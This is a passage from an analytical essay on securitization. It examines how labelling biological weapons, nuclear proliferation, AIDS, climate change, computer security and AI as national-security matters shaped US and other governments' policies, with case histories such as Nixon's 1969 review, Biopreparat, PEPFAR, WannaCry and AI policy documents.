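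This changes the earlier two-state example, in which a state gained most by building alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nuclear-armed state gets 3 if both it and its rival refrain from building biological weapons, but only 2 if it builds them alone, because weaker states copy it. If the rival builds them, the state gets 2 by refraining, since its nuclear missiles still deter an attack, and 1 by building. Refraining is best whatever the rival does, so the United States could refrain without a Soviet promise or inspectors.

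### The review

On the day Meselson testified, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for a review of chemical and biological weapons. Kissinger ordered one in May. He knew Meselson well from Harvard, and when the two met by chance at Boston airport, Kissinger asked him what to do about "your thing". Meselson sent him papers and a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger told him the novel had made an impression on the president.

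Nixon wrote in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, that there had been no such review in over 15 years. In October the staff of the National Security Council summarised the review's findings for senior officials. They reported that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility", because they were unreliable, slow to act and probably redundant in a nuclear war. Disabling agents, they said, might help in a first strike on a poorly defended country that could not hit back. Almost any industrial nation could make the weapons, but the staff knew of none that regarded them as important to its security.

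The staff set out four options. The first, a full capability, would have meant expanding the programme, and the staff called its political consequences "unacceptable" and its military value "highly doubtful at best". The other three were to keep only disabling agents, to study both attack and defence, or to study defence alone. Laird's office recommended studying defence alone, and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. This was the only option that would let the United States support a draft treaty against biological weapons that Britain had presented in August.

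Nixon renounced both lethal and disabling biological weapons in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued on 25 November. The memorandum directed Defense Secretary Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stocks, and the army destroyed them over the next few years.

The memorandum also replaced the term "chemical and biological warfare" with two separate ones, Chemical Warfare Program and Biological Research Program. Laird had already told his staff to drop the joint term, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. His stated reason was that the two programmes were different, but separating them may also have helped to protect the chemical programme.

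The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) overstates Nixon's restraint when it says that he announced an end to all research and turned Fort Detrick over to the study of cancer. The memorandum allowed research into "offensive aspects" needed to work out a defence, and although part of Fort Detrick became a cancer centre, the army kept a laboratory there for dangerous diseases.

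Nixon's review relied on national-security arguments, but it was hardly securitization in Wæver's sense, because no one declared an emergency or asked to suspend the rules. Officials compared options in memos, much as they might have for a new bomber, and concluded that biological weapons were not worth having.

### Strategy or public alarm?

The government had other reasons to act in 1969. In March 1968 an aircraft tested a spray of the nerve agent VX at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and thousands of sheep died. Meselson put the number at about 6,000, at an average of some 30 miles from the test. In July 1969 a nerve agent leaked at an American base on Okinawa and made about two dozen people ill. That year Congress was also alarmed by the army's plan to move old gas weapons across the country by rail and sink them in the Atlantic. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy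 on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the full report behind the October summary, names incidents in testing, transport and disposal as sources of the controversy. More than 5,000 scientists had signed a petition that Meselson helped to organise, and American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism from abroad.

Laird's request for a review mentioned the criticism he expected. Wampler concludes that the administration felt an urgent need to respond to the public, and reports that the next day Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved as much. By contrast, *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book by Ed Regis, doubts Regis's suggestion that the sheep influenced Nixon, since a chemical weapon killed them, and finds it more plausible that planners feared a "poor man's atomic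 bomb" in hostile hands.

The decisions help separate the two explanations because officials dealt with several kinds of weapon at once, under the same president and during the same protests.

| Weapon | What officials thought it was good for | Source of controversy | Decision by February 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | No clear military use | Secret tests, fear of epidemics | Give them up and keep defensive research |
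| Toxins, the poisons that living things make | One disabling agent worth developing | Mainly the gap left by the first decision | Give them up and keep defensive research |
| Lethal chemical weapons | Deterring a Soviet gas attack and answering one | Sheep deaths, leaks, disposal at sea | Promise not to use them first and keep a stock for retaliation |
| Tear gas and herbicides | Fighting in Vietnam | Objections from many governments | Keep using them |

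Nixon gave up the weapons that his officials could find no use for, but he kept lethal chemical weapons and tear gas. If public alarm had decided the matter, those two should have gone first, because chemical weapons had killed the sheep and American soldiers were using tear gas in a war that millions of people opposed. In 1975 the United States promised not to be the first to use herbicides in war, with narrow exceptions, but by then its war in Vietnam was over.

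The alarm did produce some rules. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) lists a law, approved six days before Nixon's announcement, that restricted the open-air testing, transport and disposal of lethal chemical agents and all biological agents. The law mostly limited exposure, as one would expect from a hazard framing. Public alarm also seems to have brought about the review, the first since the early 1950s. The alarm explains the timing better than the choice of weapons.

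Appearances mattered more in the decision on toxins, which fell between chemical and biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the right to make them. Laird wanted to ban only those made by living organisms, and Kissinger's paper for the president proposed the same. The State Department wanted to ban them all. Meselson (1970) argued in *What Policy for Toxins?* that the country would lose "nothing of important value" by treating all toxins as biological weapons. In a section on the president's credibility, he repeated a newspaper editorial's question about how Nixon could renounce one horror and accept botulism.

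Nixon chose the complete ban, and Meselson says Kissinger later told him that this section was the only thing that had mattered. Meselson was 94 when he said this, so his account should be treated with some caution, but it agrees with the rest of the record. Embarrassment can be enough to make a country give up a weapon that is of little value to it.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union led the way to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. When Nixon announced American support for the British draft, in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*,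 he said that humanity already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". When he sent the finished treaty to the Senate in 1972, he said that it would make the United States more secure, so he had both a humanitarian and a national-security argument for the ban.

The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

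Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government began a large new weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which did weapons research under cover of a civilian drug and vaccine business and worked alongside defence ministry laboratories. Soviet scientists made anthrax and plague resistant to antibiotics and prepared to produce smallpox by the ton. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, estimated that some 60,000 people worked in the whole system at its height.

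In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, whom the American government consulted, thought for years that this might be true. In 1992 he took a team to the city and found that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Meselson had done more than anyone else to persuade Washington that biological weapons were worthless, but he had been unable to tell from abroad whether Moscow was making them. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged that year that the military was responsible.

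Soviet leaders had as many nuclear weapons as the Americans and should have found biological weapons just as redundant. Wampler suggests that they suspected the United States of secretly continuing its own programme. In 1975 a Senate inquiry discovered that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept 100 grams of anthrax, along with smallpox and other agents, in defiance of Nixon's order. The discovery cannot have started the expansion of the Soviet programme, which was already under way, but it may have confirmed Soviet suspicions. American defensive research that included the study of attack gave Soviet leaders another reason for doubt.

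Domestic ambition also played a part. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, won money for molecular biology, which the state had suppressed under Stalin, by telling the government that genetic engineering would bring new weapons. He fits Bigo's point about professionals who use security talk to get budgets. Two governments with similar arsenals had judged the same weapons differently, so "low military value" depended partly on who gave the advice.

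### After the anthrax letters

In the 1990s, governments tried to add inspections to the convention. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, saying that inspections could not prove compliance and might expose American defensive research and commercial secrets. Meselson blames the failure on the drug industry's trade association, which opposed visits to factories. He recalls that after the talks collapsed, the head of Merck, a large drug company, told him that he would have welcomed such visits.

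Two months later somebody began posting anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The attacks came just after those of 11 September, and the government treated both as matters of national security.

Civilian spending on biodefence went from about $400 million in the 2001 fiscal year to a proposed $7.6 billion for 2005, including $2.5 billion for drug and vaccine purchases over several years. Biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health grew from about $50 million to more than $1.5 billion a year. A 2004 law called Project BioShield set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy treatments that had no ordinary market. Congress's auditors found that the number of laboratories registered to handle the most dangerous pathogens at the second-highest level of containment, BSL-3, rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. They also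 found that no single agency was responsible for knowing how many such laboratories the country had or needed.

New limits, mostly on access, came with the money. Laboratories had to register their stocks of listed pathogens, and staff had to pass security checks. This is what the hypothesis predicts from a security framing, except that the government was building defences rather than weapons. Some of the research has had wide medical uses.

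The letters had probably come from inside the defence programme. The Justice Department and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had posted them alone, and the department closed the case in 2010. Ivins had worked on an anthrax vaccine, and investigators argued that he feared for its future and wanted to show that the country needed it. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

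The scientific part of that evidence was genetic. The posted spores contained several rare variants, and the FBI traced the same combination to a flask in Ivins's care. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed this work at the FBI's request. It concluded in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, and that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. The Justice Department replied that its case also rested on other evidence, including Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory.

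If the FBI was right, the biodefence programme had supplied the attacker with both the material and the skill. Even if it was wrong, the growth in laboratories put dangerous germs within reach of many more people and made accidents more likely. In 2015 the Pentagon admitted that Dugway, where the nerve agent test had gone wrong in 1968, had for years mistakenly sent live anthrax to laboratories that expected dead spores, more than 80 in all.

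Large defensive programmes can also make other countries suspicious, because defensive, offensive and civilian work use much the same equipment. *Pathogens as Weapons*, Gregory Koblentz's article on biological weapons and international security, counts this among the dangers that studies of the weapons' lethality miss. Shortly before the 2001 attacks, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do it. Officials called both projects defensive, but the Americans would probably not have been reassured by that description if they had found the same projects in Russia.

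### Keeping the bomb from others

On the day Nixon renounced biological weapons, his papers also included a draft statement on ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Nixon Library's *November 25, 1969*. Under the treaty, which came into force in 1970, all members except the five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection of their nuclear materials. In return, they may have civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

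The reasons for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were almost entirely about security. China had tested a bomb in 1964, and Washington and Moscow both feared a world with twenty nuclear powers, perhaps including West Germany. The treaty has done much of what they wanted. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy had feared. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

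The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted which countries could have nuclear weapons, but it did not limit how many the five recognised powers could build. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty came into force and about 70,000 by the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The later fall to around 12,000 was due more to agreements between those two governments and the end of the Cold War than to the treaty.

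The treaty bars its other members from making nuclear weapons, and some accepted this partly for security reasons. Sweden had worked on its own bomb before giving up the idea in the 1960s. A country in that position gained inspections of its neighbours' plants as well as its own, and did not have to pay for an arms race.

### When the argument works

In the same week, the same American officials adopted opposite policies on biological and nuclear weapons, partly because nuclear weapons are harder to make. Enriched uranium and plutonium require large plants and rare skills, so the leading states could hope to deny them to others while keeping their own. Controls on advanced AI chips rest on a similar hope. Biological weapons are harder to control because any competent laboratory can grow germs. A government that cannot keep a technology from others has to persuade them not to want it, which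 is difficult while it makes the technology itself. The spread of a weapon to weaker states therefore leads governments to limit their own production only if controlling access looks hopeless.

Restraint is also easier when the leading state has a better weapon. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear ones. He kept a stock of nerve gas because officials still thought they might need it in a European war. Only the Joint Chiefs resisted giving up biological weapons, and the programme was small enough to have few other defenders.

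Verification did not decide whether the Americans gave up their biological weapons, but it had a great deal to do with whether the Soviets did. By contrast, compliance was easier to check under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed six weeks after the biological convention. That treaty allowed each side only a few sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The argument for it was strategic, since a country that feared its missiles would not get through would build more of them. Each government cared a good deal about what the other was doing, and each could check because satellites could see the big radars and launchers. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, and satellite photographs revealed the one large violation, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Photographs could not have shown that a Biopreparat factory was meant for weapons,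 because the same factory could make vaccines.

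## What happens when a health, environmental or computer-safety problem is recast as a security threat?

AIDS, climate change and insecure software were civilian problems before officials and campaigners described them as security threats. Because the problems themselves stayed much the same, we can compare what happened before and after the label changed. Weapons programmes rarely allow this comparison. Biological weapons, for example, were military from the start.

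### A virus before the Security Council

By 2000 most people with HIV lived in sub-Saharan Africa, and hardly any could get treatment. That January Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the United Nations, brought the epidemic to the Security Council, in a session chaired by Vice-President Al Gore. Supporters of treating AIDS as a security threat argued that it would weaken armies and ministries, leave a generation of orphans and bring down fragile states. Some chose the argument for its political effect. Dennis Altman, who wrote on AIDS policy, observed that presenting a health issue as a security issue moves it far up a government's agenda, when it would otherwise stay with one ministry, often a weak one.

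In July 2000 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1308*. Its preamble warned that the HIV/AIDS pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". Its requests dealt almost entirely with peacekeepers. The resolution encouraged governments to offer their troops education, treatment, and voluntary and confidential testing, but did not require any action.

*HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System* (Rushton, 2009) uses British telegrams obtained under freedom of information law to show that the vote hid a good deal of doubt. The Russian and Chinese delegates did not speak at the January and July meetings. France initially objected, and many countries that supply peacekeepers opposed the resolution. Even the British Foreign Office, which supported it, worried four days before the vote that the text did not obviously fall within the Council's powers. In the last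 two days, the negotiators removed the only clause in which the Council "decides" something. Rushton thinks no permanent member would have wanted to be seen vetoing a resolution about so many dying people, so the votes do not prove that the members believed the security argument.

The resolution did change peacekeeping. Most large missions gained full-time AIDS advisers, and troops got condoms, emergency kits for use after possible exposure to the virus, and free voluntary tests. These are limits on exposure, and Rushton doubts they count as the emergency measures described in the 1998 book. The Council met on AIDS again in 2001, 2003 and 2005, then dropped the subject for several years.

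Weak evidence was one reason for this. In 2005 Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins reported to UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, that writers had been copying alarming infection rates for soldiers from one secondary source to another. Rushton and Colin McInnes later argued, in *HIV/AIDS and securitization theory* (2013), that a security claim can lose acceptance when it does not match the facts. Their point qualifies the Copenhagen School's view that a threat need not be real for people to accept it. The Council did return to AIDS in 2011, again mostly to discuss its own missions.

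### How much of the money came from the label?

UNAIDS estimated that about $1.6 billion was available for AIDS in poorer countries in 2001 and about $10 billion in 2007. The largest new source was the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, or PEPFAR, for which George W. Bush promised $15 billion over five years in January 2003. The programme had 66,700 Africans on antiretroviral drugs in 2004 and 3.9 million by 2011.

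Feldbaum (2009) gives the security label some of the credit in *The HIV/AIDS – National Security Nexus*, a history of the subject from 1985 to 2007 that draws on 27 interviews. He concluded that the Council's meetings and an American intelligence report published in 2000 contributed to the increase. Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, told the UN General Assembly in 2001 that he knew of "no enemy in war more insidious or vicious than AIDS". The Bush Center's *Global health should be a foreign policy tool* goes further and claims that, after the attacks of September 2001, the administration designed PEPFAR to advance national security.

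But the Bush Center made that claim nearly 23 years after the programme began. When Bush announced it, he called it "a work of mercy". Evangelical Christians and AIDS activists had pressed for it, and treatment had become affordable. A year's drugs for one patient cost more than $10,000 in the late 1990s, but in 2001 Cipla, an Indian manufacturer, offered them for about $350. The other large new source of money, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, grew out of a special session of the General Assembly in 2001. Rushton found remarkably little security talk at that session, even though it met only a year after Resolution 1308.

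PEPFAR's choice of countries fits medical need better than strategy. In 2002 American intelligence warned that the next wave of infections would come in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Russia, India and China. PEPFAR's first fifteen focus countries included Nigeria and Ethiopia but not Russia, India or China. Most of the others on the list were African countries with high infection rates and little strategic weight, such as Zambia and Namibia. The comparison is imperfect, because Washington would have found it awkward to run clinics in Russia or China under any policy. The security label probably helped bring AIDS to the attention of presidents and foreign ministers, but cheap drugs and pressure from religious groups and activists did at least as much to secure the money that followed.

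Calling AIDS a security threat also did not protect the funding for AIDS relief. According to Think Global Health's *Global Fund, PEPFAR, and U.S. Foreign Policy*, foreign policymakers rank national security and economic power as vital interests and humanitarian aid as a contingent one. This gives advocates for the sick a reason to invoke security, but later governments need not agree with them. When the second Trump administration halted much foreign aid in early 2025, defenders of AIDS relief made the security argument again. One example is Healthbeat's guest essay *Why cuts to global AIDS relief threaten U.S. health, economic growth* (2025), which discusses the damage to America's own safety.

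### Soldiers, officials and churches

The best-known warning about treating a health problem as a security threat is Stefan Elbe's *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006). Elbe accepted that the security label could raise awareness and money, but feared it would also move the response from civil society to military and intelligence bodies, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. States might spend their AIDS money on soldiers and elites first, because those groups keep order, and rich countries might help only as far as their own interests required. Calling the illness an overwhelming threat could also undo years of work to persuade people that those who have it are not dangerous. Elbe concluded that securitization theory cannot settle whether these dangers outweigh the benefits.

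Some of what Elbe feared happened. Feldbaum found that governments classified public health data, including infection rates in armed forces, and that health workers and security officials often wanted different things. The Council's resolution put uniformed personnel first. Elbe's fear about civil liberties fits the UN record less well, because UN missions kept testing voluntary.

Civilians kept control of the American programme, PEPFAR. Bush put it under a coordinator in the State Department, civilian aid and health agencies spent most of the money, and the Defense Department ran a much smaller scheme for foreign armies. Social conservatives had more influence than the military on what the programme did. The article *She's Married, She's Faithful, She's Dying* traces how the political forces that created PEPFAR also tied it to their own moral rules. Congress required that a third of the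 money for prevention go to promoting abstinence until marriage, and that groups receiving funds declare their opposition to prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the declaration requirement for American organisations in 2013.

Feldbaum's most favourable cases for security framing come from governments that feared for their own armies. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, began campaigning against AIDS after learning that many of the officers he had sent to Cuba for training carried the virus. In Thailand the army tested its conscripts from 1989, which gave the government unusually good figures, and infections among conscripts fell after a national campaign for condom use in brothels. Feldbaum concludes that the fight against AIDS clearly benefited where policymakers framed the disease as a direct threat to national security "and prioritized the disease". Prioritizing it may explain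 most of the gain, since governments that make a disease a priority tend to do better against it, however they frame it.

No government built anything dangerous in the name of fighting AIDS. As with climate change, there was no rival to outbuild. The Soviet KGB did exploit the epidemic in the 1980s by spreading the false story that American scientists had created the virus at Fort Detrick.

### Who gained from climate security?

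Daniel Deudney raised doubts about environmental security in a 1990 article in the journal *Millennium*. Besides arguing that armies are poorly suited to dealing with pollution, he argued that environmental damage was unlikely to cause wars between states. Countries can usually buy resources more cheaply than they can conquer them, and a country ruined by drought or erosion is in a poor position to attack anyone. He also thought it unwise to use nationalist feeling to promote a cause that depends on people thinking beyond their own nation.

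The Clinton administration nevertheless adopted the idea and created a senior Pentagon post for environmental security in 1993. Rita Floyd's *Security and the Environment* (2010) draws on interviews with people who had run the policy. Floyd distinguishes between securitization that benefits whatever is under threat and securitization that benefits the people making the claim, and she puts the American policy in the second group. In her account, the main beneficiary was the security establishment, which had lost its chief enemy in 1991 and needed new reasons for its budget. This fits Bigo's picture of security professionals. Her verdict is a little harsh, because the Pentagon did clean up polluted bases and helped Russia deal with radioactive waste from submarines, though the law required much of the cleanup anyway. The policy disappeared from the government's agenda under George W. Bush.

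An appeal to security also won the armed forces an exemption from a limit on pollution. At the Kyoto climate negotiations in 1997, American diplomats, pressed by the Pentagon, obtained an agreement that countries need not count fuel burned in multilateral military operations towards their national emissions totals.

In April 2007 Britain, then president of the UN Security Council, called the Council's first debate on climate change. More than fifty delegations spoke. Papua New Guinea's representative, speaking for Pacific island states, said that their people faced dangers no less serious than those of nations threatened by guns and bombs. China replied that the Council had neither the expertise nor the right membership, and the main group of developing countries objected that it was intruding on the work of bodies in which every state has a vote. The debate ended without a resolution. In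 December 2021 the Council voted on a text that would have made climate change a regular part of its work on conflict. Twelve of the fifteen members supported it, India voted against, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

Governments have since often called climate change a security threat but have done little as a result. The White House's 2015 National Security Strategy named climate change as a threat, according to *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, and the next administration's 2017 strategy dropped it. McLaren and Corry (2023), in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!*, point out that no government has rationed carbon or attacked another country's power stations to stop their emissions, though governments took far-reaching measures against terrorism. Security bodies have mostly used climate change to justify what they were already planning.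 They have strengthened bases against floods and storms, and cut emissions where this did not affect their ability to fight.

McLaren and Corry mainly argue that people can also present climate policy itself as the threat. In that framing, protesters, migrants and rapid emissions cuts endanger a way of life that depends on fossil fuels. George H. W. Bush's administration declared in 1992 that this way of life was "not up for negotiation". McLaren and Corry collect evidence that governments already respond in this way, from new laws against climate protest to harsher treatment of migrants. If they are right, a government can take exceptional measures over the climate without reducing emissions.

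McLaren and Corry also suggest that this kind of security talk should make such a government more interested in technologies that promise to cool the planet later, such as reflecting sunlight back into space, because they let people keep their present habits. They offer this as a plausible future rather than a forecast, and the evidence for it is still thin. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor trials. But the agency is a civilian body, and the reason it gave was the danger of abrupt changes in the climate. Someone could want the technology for that reason without caring about protecting anybody's way of life.

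### What the label does to readers

People who present climate change as a security threat often hope to win over conservatives, who tend to trust the armed forces. In a study published in 2012, Teresa Myers and her colleagues tested this idea with an online experiment, run in December 2010 on a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans. They randomly assigned each person one of three articles, all about 610 words long with the same structure. One described the harm climate change does to nature, another the harm to public health, and the third the harm to national security. Each also described the benefits of acting. The researchers counted readers' clicks on sentences that made them hopeful and on sentences that made them angry.

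Myers and her co-authors had already sorted the readers into six audiences, from the Alarmed (16 percent), who wanted action, to the Dismissive (14 percent), who rejected the science. Overall, the health article produced the most hope and the least anger, and the security article the least hope and the most anger, though the difference in hope was only marginally significant. The Doubtful and the Dismissive, who lean conservative, reacted most angrily to the security article. The two sentences that angered them most reported that the Pentagon considered global warming a key issue and that limiting it would also make the country safer. The researchers suggest that these readers may have felt that someone was misusing a value they cared about, or may not have believed the claim.

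Other audiences reacted differently. The security article made the Alarmed slightly more hopeful than the other articles did, and also angrier. The Concerned, the next most worried group, were most hopeful after reading the article about nature, which also made them angrier than the security article did. Readers in the middle showed little anger after any of the articles. Anger need not hurt the cause, because Alarmed readers who are angry about the damage may be more willing to act.

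The articles' proposals, as well as their themes, may have made readers hopeful. More than half of those who read the health article marked as hopeful a sentence describing towns where people could walk and cycle more safely. A security article with an equally pleasant proposal might have done better. The study also had no group that read nothing, so its results show how the articles compare but not how far any of them moved people from their starting point.

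Later work has made the ranking less certain. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies of health messages about the environment, with 183,486 participants in all. It lists two studies that compared the hope raised by health and security messages, and neither found a difference. Health messages raised support for environmental policy more than messages about nature did in six comparisons and did no better in four. In comparisons that measured whether people took political action, health messages did no better in four and worse in two. The trials also reported their methods poorly, and only 8 of the 44 randomised ones met at least three of the review's five quality criteria.

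This evidence can't show what governments will do under either framing. Myers and her co-authors measured how people reacted to one article on one day, without the competing messages they would normally encounter. A minister who accepts the security argument may also have a budget to defend, and the American officials Floyd studied didn't need public enthusiasm to adopt it. A security label can therefore change how a ministry spends its money even if it annoys many voters.

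### From broken software to national defence

Computer security began as engineers' efforts to make machines do what their owners intended. By the 2000s governments were treating it as a matter of national survival. Lene Hansen and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum analysed this change in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009) and argued that security talk about computers has three features.

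Hansen and Nissenbaum identify three features of how computer safety is framed as a security threat. In the first, which they call hypersecuritization, speakers describe a chain of failures in which an attack on networks brings down banks, then power and water, then public order, although nothing of the kind has ever happened. The second is an appeal to everyday security practices. Most people have dealt with a virus or a stolen card number, so the imagined disaster feels like a larger version of something familiar, and a careless employee can look like a weak point in the nation's defences. The third is technification, which means handing the question to technical experts and presenting their answers as politically neutral. Because few outsiders can check the experts, Hansen and Nissenbaum worried that a highly political question would seem to be beyond politics.

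Their main example was Estonia. In spring 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial, floods of junk traffic knocked the websites of banks, newspapers and ministries offline for days at a time. Estonian ministers compared this to a military attack, and newspapers called it the first cyberwar. Nobody died, and many technical specialists thought the comparison to war absurd. In 2008 NATO accredited a cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

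Some people have used public health as a model for computer security. In 2010 Scott Charney, a senior security executive at Microsoft, proposed that a computer should have to show something like a health certificate, proving that it was up to date and free of known infections, before it got full access to the internet. Schools that require vaccination follow the same principle. The law professor Deirdre Mulligan and the computer scientist Fred Schneider argued in 2011 that computer security should be treated as a public good, like public health, so that the state could require people to take precautions that also protect others' machines. Japan had already tried a mild version. Starting in 2006, internet providers there told customers when their computers were infected and directed them to a tool to clean them.

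These proposals apply risk logic to software, but they have difficulties. Disconnecting an infected computer may also cut off its owner's telephone, and somebody has to inspect private machines to decide which are infected. Unlike germs, criminals and spies read about each new defence and look for a way round it. Wæver's objection to environmental security, that nobody intends the harm, does not apply to computers because the harm is usually intended.

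Security agencies also differ from health agencies in how they handle newly discovered dangers. A health agency that finds a new route of infection normally warns doctors. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the manufacturer, which will repair it for everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw to enter the computers of foreign governments. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, showed that the US National Security Agency set aside about $25 million in 2013 to buy such flaws from private sellers. The agency spies on foreign networks and also protects some American ones, so it has to choose between those aims each time it learns of a flaw.

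### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking computer files and demanding payment to release them. It spread without anyone having to open an attachment and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the National Health Service's 236 trusts. Hospitals turned away ambulances, and the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, estimated that they cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, halted most of the spread by registering a web address he found in the code. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

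WannaCry spread so fast because it used a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A group called the Shadow Brokers had published the tool in April, and former American officials told *The Washington Post* that the National Security Agency had developed it and used it for more than five years. The agency has not publicly confirmed this. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, reportedly after the agency warned it that the tool had been stolen. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the U.S. military. In June, attackers whom Washington and London identified as Russian military officers used the same tool in NotPetya, a program that destroyed data at shipping, drug and food companies. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

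Unlike in the AIDS case, a security agency had built something dangerous and lost control of it. The agency was not the only cause of the outbreak, since Microsoft wrote the faulty software and North Korea, if the two governments are right, launched the attack. The affected hospitals had not installed a fix that had been available for two months, and regular updating is a practice the public-health model is meant to promote. An authority with the power Charney wanted could have limited the damage without changing anything at the intelligence agency.

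Defenders of keeping some flaws secret argue that spies need them, and that disclosure protects few people if no one else would have found the same flaw. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined a private collection of more than 200 such flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 6 percent of them in a typical year. That figure supports the defenders as long as an agency can keep its flaws secret. WannaCry's makers did not have to find the flaw themselves, because the Shadow Brokers had published a finished tool for exploiting it.

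In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding which security flaws to disclose. A board of officials from several departments weighs the benefit to intelligence against the risk to the public, and the government says it discloses most of the flaws it considers. The departments of defence, commerce, energy and the treasury have seats on the board, along with the CIA. The health department has no standing seat, although hospitals had been among WannaCry's best-known victims that May.

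The security label explains less of the decision to keep the Windows flaw than the sequence of events suggests. The National Security Agency, which made that decision, had been breaking into other countries' communications since 1952, long before ministers spoke of cyberwar. Its main job was to read foreign messages, so it would have wanted flaws in Windows whatever anyone called the problem. Talk of digital disaster did help the agency and the military grow, and since 2010 one officer has led both the agency and the Pentagon's Cyber Command.

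## What has treating AI as a national-security matter produced so far?

American officials were treating AI as a national-security matter years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to advise on how the country could keep its lead in AI. The commission published its interim report in November 2019. Much of the security talk therefore came before the large investments and the strongest models, and we can check what governments did afterwards.

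### How the framing spread

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tagged passages in their twenty-five American texts with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization". They took some codes from securitization theory and added others after reading the texts once. In the commission's interim report, "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the tags and "regulation" 3.34 percent. In President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60 percent and 20.32 percent. The interim report also mentioned China 696 times.

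They attribute the contrast mainly to the two bodies' different jobs, because a commission on national security looks for threats, while a White House order addressed to the whole government also has to cover hiring, housing and medicine. They also consider whether the president's party matters, since the threat-heavy documents mostly date from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-heavy ones from Biden's, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

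The study covers only American texts, and the researchers picked government documents that explicitly discussed security or technological risk, so the results can't show how common either kind of talk is. The article reports no check on whether two people would tag the same passage the same way. It also compares a 2019 advisory report with a 2023 order that has legal force, so the year, author and purpose all differ at once.

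A document's vocabulary can be a poor guide to the policy behind it. Biden's executive order on AI emphasized risk, but its strictest rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. His administration also imposed the chip export controls, the most consequential security measure on AI so far. Trump's second administration has talked repeatedly about beating China, but it loosened those controls.

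In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Jinghan Zeng (2021) argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. This works because of an old anxiety about falling behind in technology, the ruling party's worries about its own survival, and competition with the United States. In the Copenhagen School's scheme, a leader asks an audience for permission to break the rules, whereas Beijing, in Zeng's account, mostly wants its audience to join in. He also thinks the effort could backfire, because inward-looking technological nationalism may harm the AI industry it is supposed to strengthen.

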